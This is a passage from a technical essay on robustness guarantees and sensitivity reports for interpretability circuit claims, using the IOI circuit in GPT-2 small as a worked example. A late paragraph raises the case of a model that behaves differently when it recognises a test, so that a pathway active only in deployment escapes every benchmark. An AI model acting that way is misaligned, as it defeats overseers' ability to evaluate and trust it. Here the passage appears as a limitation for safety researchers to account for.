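| Unfamiliar settings, poses and weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |

The guarantee doesn't cover these gains, since the shifted datasets differ from the original by far more than one image. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because the experimenters test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100%. A circuit that is right 94% of the time where the full model is right 7% of the time also isn't reproducing the model's behaviour. In a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by only about two percentage points.

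The method is fast when the search scores each example separately, because all the copies can reuse those scores. For ResNet-101, 1,000 copies took 2.4 times as long as a single search, whereas rerunning the whole search for each copy would have taken about 1,000 times as long.

### An average with a guaranteed margin

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, guarantees an average score instead of a circuit. The researcher first states which prompts and which interventions the average covers, then samples from them. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error after n samples:

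margin = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

Here α is the acceptable chance of error. With α = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the margin is √(3.69/4,000) ≈ 0.030. If a circuit recovers an average of 97% of the behaviour in the sample, the true average is at least 94% with 95% confidence.

This holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result every hundred prompts and stops once it looks good has many chances to get a misleading result. Asiaee therefore divides the 5% error probability, α, among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6α/(π²n²). These shares add up to α, so the interval stays valid however often the researcher looks, but the margin is wider, at 0.070 for 2,000 samples.

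A betting version recovers the lost precision. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one coin and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The method rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 coins. When the scores hardly vary, a gambler betting against a wrong m gets there quickly. On the IOI circuits, the margin at 2,000 samples was about 0.005. Showing that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% took 102 samples, compared with 1,875 for the Hoeffding version. Across Asiaee's experiments, the betting version typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples.

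A guaranteed average can still hide rare failures. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a stricter margin for each. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses related tests to limit the share of false discoveries across a large set of sparse autoencoder features.

### Missed components and adversarial combinations

Even when a circuit is stable or has a margin on an average, the search may have overlooked an important component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, proposed an early check for this. They used gradients to estimate every component's effect at once, which is fast but can miss some effects. They set aside the 1,024 components with the highest estimates and patched random groups of the rest. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of groups with and without it. They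 then used a statistical test to turn these comparisons into an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed, at confidence levels of up to 99.9%.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. None of the other guarantees has been tested at that scale. However, the limit assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. Suppose two components can fully replace each other, and patching both removes 4 logits. If each random group includes a given component 1% of the time, the comparison gives each of them an effect of only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 logits. With enough samples, the test could confirm that no missed component has an effect above 0.1 logits, even though the behaviour depends entirely on this pair.

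*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) addresses combinations more directly. It splits a language model's weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Training encourages a split in which only a few pieces matter on any one input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. This version of the method searches for the combinations that change the output most, whereas an earlier version tested random ones.

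Suppose a circuit leaves out 100 pieces as unneeded, but 50 of them each raise the logit difference by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit difference unchanged, so an ordinary faithfulness test would find no problem. Removing a random half typically changes it by about 0.5. An adversary who removes only the 50 that raise it lowers it by 5.

This is a stronger test but not a proof, because the search may fail to find the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues describe both random and adversarial sampling as approximations to checking every possible ablation. Their four-layer model has 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small.

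It's also unclear how much robustness to demand. The worst combination may put the model in a state that no prompt produces. Requiring robustness to that state could force researchers to count as necessary some pieces that make no difference in normal use. But if they exclude all unnatural states, they can't test what would happen if a developer removed part of the model, because that removal also creates an unnatural state.

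### What lies outside each guarantee

| Guarantee | Largest model tested | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified circuit | Image classifier with 72 filters | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit | Inputs outside the radius, and backups that only an ablation activates |
| Certified circuit | GPT-2 small | 2.4 times one search, if scores are reusable | Whether the circuit is faithful, and larger changes to the dataset |
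| Certified average | GPT-2 small | 102 to 1,545 samples per IOI claim with betting | Rare failures, and prompts or interventions outside the stated set |
| Limit on missed components | Pythia-12B | Many patches of random groups | Components that matter only in combination |
| Adversarial training of weight pieces | 67-million-parameter language model | Training a full decomposition | Damaging combinations that the search doesn't find |

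Even used together, these methods don't cover prompts unlike those the researcher chose. Only the verified circuits and the weight pieces come with a systematic check of many internal states at once. The verifier checks some unnatural mixtures, because it combines a circuit running on one image with activations from another. But both images must lie within the radius, so it doesn't cover every unnatural combination of in-range units that a trained patch might find.

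### Choosing the radius

Let W(ρ) be the worst score a circuit can get when a violation has size at most ρ. As ρ grows, W(ρ) can only fall or stay the same. A certificate at radius ρ proves that W(ρ) is still high enough to support the claim, and the tipping point is the radius at which W first becomes too low. A certified radius is therefore a lower limit on the tipping point, but the reader still has to judge whether real violations will stay within that radius. Rosenbaum's Γ works the same way. In the earlier example with 100 matched pairs, the conclusion is certified at Γ = 2 but not at Γ = 3.

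In Hadad and colleagues' MNIST experiments, 46% of the circuits found by testing only sample images satisfied the input guarantee at a radius of 0.005, 19% at 0.01 and none at 0.05. So more than half had a tipping point below 0.005, a change no viewer would notice on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Requiring a larger radius strengthens the claim but also enlarges the circuit. At a radius of 0.005, the verified circuits averaged 14.5 of the 34 neurons, and at 0.05 they averaged 28.8. In the taxiing network, the circuits already included 7.9 of the 8 filters on average at a radius of 0.01. A researcher can nearly always get a certificate by choosing a tiny radius or keeping almost the whole network, but neither would support an interesting claim about a mechanism.

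Asiaee's choice of interventions also acts as a radius. In one experiment, he compressed a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a layer. He then swapped some of these units' values for their values on another image, in both the original and compressed networks. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim of at least 90% agreement is therefore certifiable at the lower swap rate and false at the higher one, and the statistics don't determine which rate matters. Similarly, the KL tipping point doesn't determine which shifts in the prompts matter.

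Hadad and colleagues took some radii from the ranges used in earlier verification studies and chose others to balance circuit size against robustness. These choices are sensible for comparing algorithms, but a developer would need to choose the radius based on the changes expected in deployment, which can be far larger. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments on the input guarantee was 0.015, and two photographs of the same bird taken a second apart can differ by more than that in thousands of pixels.

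## What would a sensitivity report for one circuit claim look like?

A tipping point means little unless it is compared with the size of something that could plausibly happen. Few circuits have enough published measurements for that comparison, but researchers have been testing the IOI circuit for four years. Nobody appears to have published a sensitivity report for any circuit, so the one below is an illustration assembled from the published IOI figures.

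### The claim and the measured effect

The claim is that, on IOI prompts, the circuit's 26 heads account for at least 80% of what GPT-2 small's attention heads contribute to the logit difference. The claim leaves out the MLPs because Wang and colleagues kept them running when testing the circuit. "IOI prompts" means the sentences made by filling their 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but a developer would have to derive one from what the safety case requires.

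Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for circuit results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues are an exception, giving 95% intervals over their 1,000 prompt pairs for the knockout measurements of interactions discussed earlier.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
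| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |
| Cross-interaction (all, minus the two separate drops) | −2.52 ± 0.08 |

The knockout estimate of the circuit's effect is N = 4.75 logits, and the total effect of the heads is T = 3.68 logits. The earlier formula for a share claim, N − τT, gives a tipping point of 4.75 − 0.8 × 3.68 = 1.81 logits. If more than 1.81 of the 4.75 logits are wrongly attributed to the circuit, the claim is false.

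| Threat | Tipping point | Known effect of the same kind | Verdict on the 80% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 1.81 logits | At most about 0.26 logits | Holds |
| Interaction with heads outside the circuit | 1.81 logits | 2.52 logits | Fails, unless the circuit gets credit for the interaction |
| Other replacement values and test settings | 7 percentage points below the original 87% | More than 100 percentage points | Fails, unless the claim names the settings |
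| Other mixes of prompts | Roughly 0.02 nats | No published figure for real text | Undecided |
| Unnatural internal states | 1.81 logits | No published figure for these knockouts | Undecided |

### How the entries come about

The interaction is large enough to decide whether the claim holds. It is 2.52 logits, or 53% of the circuit's own effect, and the claim's tipping point is 38%. Without the interaction, the circuit accounts for 2.24 of the 3.68 logits, or 61%. This is also its faithfulness in this experiment, because ablating everything else removes the other 1.44 logits. With the interaction, the circuit accounts for 129%. A claim of "at least 80%" is therefore true only if the interaction is credited to the circuit, which the claim doesn't specify.

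Any share claim about this circuit whose tipping point is below about half of the measured effect would fail in the same way. A claim of at least 50% has a tipping point of 2.91 logits, or 61% of the effect, so it holds. Allowing for sampling error by setting every estimate to the unfavourable end of its interval changes neither verdict. The interaction also appears on most prompts, not just a few odd ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

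The original score of 87% cleared the same threshold, but with different settings. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and kept each circuit head running only at the word positions where they thought it mattered. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices, resample ablation lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads, at the circuit's own positions, raised the median well above 100%, and some combinations gave scores below 0%. Even using more ABC prompts to compute the averages raised the score. Because the score varies this much, a margin of 7 percentage points gives a claim very little support unless the claim fixes the settings in advance and explains why they suit it.

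The entry for prompts is a rough estimate. Miller and colleagues report that the middle half of the prompts spans up to 50 percentage points of faithfulness. If the scores were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 37 points, and the formula from the discussion of prompt shifts would give 0.07² / (2 × 0.37²) ≈ 0.02 nats. The real scores include extreme outliers, so anyone with the model could get a better estimate by computing this from the individual prompts.

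The result probably depends partly on the order of the names. Faithfulness is consistently higher on BABA prompts, where the repeated name comes first, than on ABBA prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without patching. It traces a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed clusters that depended strongly on name order, and the heads received different signals in different clusters. A proper report would therefore have a separate line for each order.

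Liu and Chen provide the nearest figures for unnatural states. When they clamped later neurons to their natural ranges in unmodified GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, none of the successful whole-activation patches and 0.3% of the successful DAS patches lost more than a typical logit difference. But those patches changed one state in the residual stream, while a knockout replaces dozens of heads at once. A typical logit difference on this task is also around 3.5, so their check could miss a loss of 1.81 logits, which is enough to overturn the claim. The check can also barely detect unnatural combinations of ordinary activations.

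### A circuit that does too well

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on prompts where it should fail. These prompts have added sentences such as "Mary was happy", so both names repeat and discarding the repeated name no longer works. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

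| How often "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (ordinary IOI) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model performs worse, as expected, but the circuit's performance hardly changes. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to the test itself. When they run the circuit alone, the ablation replaces the paths from all words except the second "John" with averages, so only information from that word reaches the duplicate token and induction heads. The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" repeats too. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John", which is always the name to avoid.

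A claim of "at least 80%" can't fail on these prompts because the ratio only rises, so the claim also needs an upper limit. With a limit of 120%, it fails once about 38% of the prompts mention Mary three times, or about 85% mention her twice. An average can also hide the problem. If 16% of the prompts mention Mary three times and the rest are ordinary, the average ratio is exactly 1, even though the circuit is too weak on the ordinary prompts and far too strong on the others. Nobody has published how common such sentences are in the text people give to language models, so we can't compare these percentages with real use to settle this line of the report.

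### The same data, two other claims

The claim "these heads matter" has a threshold of zero, so its tipping point is the whole effect of 4.75 logits. Subtracting the full interaction still leaves more than 2 logits. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because ablating the 118 other heads, over four times as many, has an effect of only 1.44 logits. The claim also holds on the altered prompts, where Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits and found all of the original heads again. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original when "Mary" appeared twice and 85% when the name appeared three times. The claim is about the 26 heads as a group, though, and wouldn't justify the same confidence in each one.

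The other tipping point applies to the claim that "nothing else does this." It is the distance between the decision boundary and the logit difference left after ablating the circuit. The intact model's logit difference is about 3.56, so ablating the circuit leaves about 3.56 − 4.75 = −1.19. Another route would have to add only about 1.2 logits for the model to prefer the right name again on average.

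Heads outside the circuit can have a larger influence than that. Wang and colleagues tested for missing pathways by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should perform alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or formed one of the known groups. But a greedy search, which chose heads one at a time to widen the gap, found sets that left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, over two and a half times the margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. These knockouts removed only part of the circuit, so the comparison is inexact, but it is enough to reject any confident version of the claim.

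The published averages also don't give the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the right name after the knockout, and those prompts matter most here. An interval of ±0.14 over 1,000 pairs implies that the circuit's effect has a standard deviation of about 2.3 logits. If the logit difference left after the knockout varies as much and follows a normal distribution, the share is about 30%.

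A good faithfulness score would not have revealed that backup heads were missing. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It differed from the full model by only 0.1 logits, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the circuit that omits all eight known backups.

### Does the number separate true claims from false ones?

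Nobody has tested this for circuits. The nearest evidence comes from physiology, where Alexandre and Finc (2026), in *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, studied how brain and body signals predict one another. They draw an arrow from breathing to heart rate, for example, if past breathing improves the prediction of heart rate beyond what the heart's own past and the other signals provide. A hidden driver that reaches two signals at different times can fake such an arrow. They therefore calculate a robustness value for each arrow:

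1. Subtract the source signal's contribution from the target signal, so that no arrow remains.
2. Add a simulated driver to both signals, with a shorter delay for the source.
3. Find the lowest strength at which the arrow is as large as it was originally.
4. Repeat this for 20 kinds of driver and keep the weakest one that works.

They measure a driver's strength as its share of a signal's variance, and take the larger of the two shares. In 64 simulated recordings, their method found 265 true arrows and 36 false ones caused by a hidden driver. Robustness values separated the two with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.40 for arrow size. Size did worse than guessing because a slow, persistent driver can produce a large false arrow while contributing little of the variance. The IOI knockouts are a similar reason for caution about large effects, since the largest figure, 129%, is the one that includes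 the interaction.

Alexandre and Finc made the values more informative by dividing them by the strength of a measured driver, breathing. On the simulated arrows where this was possible, the AUC was 0.94. A driver weaker than breathing could have produced 56% of the fake arrows but only 4% of the true ones. However, this comparison included only 16 fake arrows.

Nobody knows which arrows are true in real recordings, so the researchers ran the analysis with and without the breathing signal. They compared the arrows that appeared only when the signal was hidden, which breathing probably helps to cause, with the arrows that appeared both times.

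| Recordings | AUC of robustness relative to breathing | AUC of arrow size | Stable brain–heart arrows that a driver no stronger than breathing could fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.75 | 0.70 | 49% |
| Awake, watching videos | 0.63 | 0.68 | 94% |
| Awake, mostly working with robots | 0.65 | 0.54 | 79% |

The method's advantage over plain effect size is small in sleep and reversed in one of the awake datasets. But these scores may understate how well the method works, because they treat arrows that are present either way as true, and other hidden drivers could have produced those arrows.

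A robustness value is also only an upper bound on the strength a driver needs, because a kind of driver outside the 20 might need less. When Alexandre and Finc simulated a driver that changed a signal's amplitude, a type their search didn't include, the fake arrow looked as robust as the true ones and the AUC fell to 0.36. The values have no confidence intervals either.

The tipping point for a circuit can be calculated with simple arithmetic and needs no search. The benchmark beside it has the same limitation, since 2.52 logits is only the interaction measured on one set of prompts. Researchers could test margins directly with Liu and Chen's planted pathways. They could make the same circuit claims about models with and without a planted alternative, and check whether the claims with larger margins are more often true. Several plausible distance scores did worse than guessing in Liu and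 Chen's benchmark, which is a good reason not to assume that margins would do well.

### Known pathways as a guide to unknown ones

*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) and *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) both recommend benchmarking but warn that comparing a hidden cause with a measured one can't rule out a stronger hidden cause. Both consider the comparison most useful when researchers already know a lot about what drives the system, and researchers don't know that much about most circuits.

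Benchmarking can go wrong even when the hidden cause resembles the measured one. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) simulated a hidden variable identical to a measured one. An informal comparison badly underestimated how much the hidden variable could matter, while a formal procedure recovered the right values.

A similar mistake is possible in patching. Suppose a researcher noises name mover 9.9 in the intact model to estimate how strong a missing head might be. The measured effect would be about a ninth of the effect of denoising 9.9. An effect measured in the intact model can even have the wrong sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that backup head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. The benchmark for a claim that "nothing else does this" should therefore be measured in a model in which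 the circuit is already ablated.

The report should also cover groups of heads. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) benchmarks against sets of covariates as well as single ones, leaving out several at a time and averaging the result. The same method could work for heads, and would be more realistic than testing only single heads because heads in the IOI circuit depend so much on one another.

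Another approach is to look at past mistakes. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) is about studies that follow two groups before and after only one of them receives a treatment. Any apparent effect before the treatment must be bias, so its size suggests how large the bias might be afterwards. The counterpart for circuits would be a record of the pathways that published circuits left out and how strong those pathways were. Such a record would be a better guide to what researchers tend to miss than the strongest pathway they found, but it would include only the omissions that somebody later discovered.

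### Threats that act together

Each threat's tipping point is calculated as if no other threat were present. The 50% claim still holds with an interaction of 2.52 logits, but that uses most of its 2.91-logit margin, leaving only 0.39 logits for unnatural states and anything else that could inflate the circuit's credit. Threats expressed in logits can be added this way, and a report should give the remaining margin along with the separate verdicts.

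Adding up the threats is still too simple, because they aren't independent. Interactions tend to grow the further a patch moves an activation, so a more extreme replacement may produce both a less natural state and a larger interaction. A better approach, which requires more runs but no new theory, is to repeat the knockouts with several threats present at once, for instance on prompts where both names repeat and with different replacement values.

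A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a harder problem. GPT-2 small presumably doesn't do this, but a safety case would be about models that might. Every benchmark would then come from prompts on which the model behaved well, and a pathway that operates only in deployment could be stronger than any of those benchmarks. Anthropic's combination of realistic prompts and steering helps only if the steering works and the prompts include the situations in which the model would misbehave. Otherwise, the report should say that its margins apply only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

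### False comfort, and the case for more testing

Critics of the E-value worried that people would use it automatically, and some do. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, states that E-values above 1.25 are generally considered to indicate causal effects. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.04, which a very weak confounder could explain. The study also gives 9 as the E-value for tobacco and lung cancer, but 9 is roughly the risk ratio, and the corresponding E-value is about 17.5.

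A circuit report with a single headline number would invite the same treatment. Zhang and Ding argue that no general threshold for a robustness value exists, because the right one depends on the problem and on how many important covariates the study already includes. A circuit report should therefore list the pathways that researchers tested next to the margin. This list would fit naturally in Lin and Liu's disclosure protocol, which already requires authors to explain how their conclusions change if an assumption fails. The table should also keep the undecided lines, which in the IOI report are as informative as the verdicts because they identify the experiments that would help most.

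Some researchers may reasonably prefer to spend their time on those experiments. When a direct test is available, it is usually better than a bound, and no margin should excuse skipping it. But nobody can test every combination of heads, and the margin helps researchers decide which to try and when to stop. For the 50% claim, they would look for anything that could take away another 0.39 logits, starting with groups of heads that might interact. For the 80% claim, they need to decide how to attribute the interaction before running anything else.
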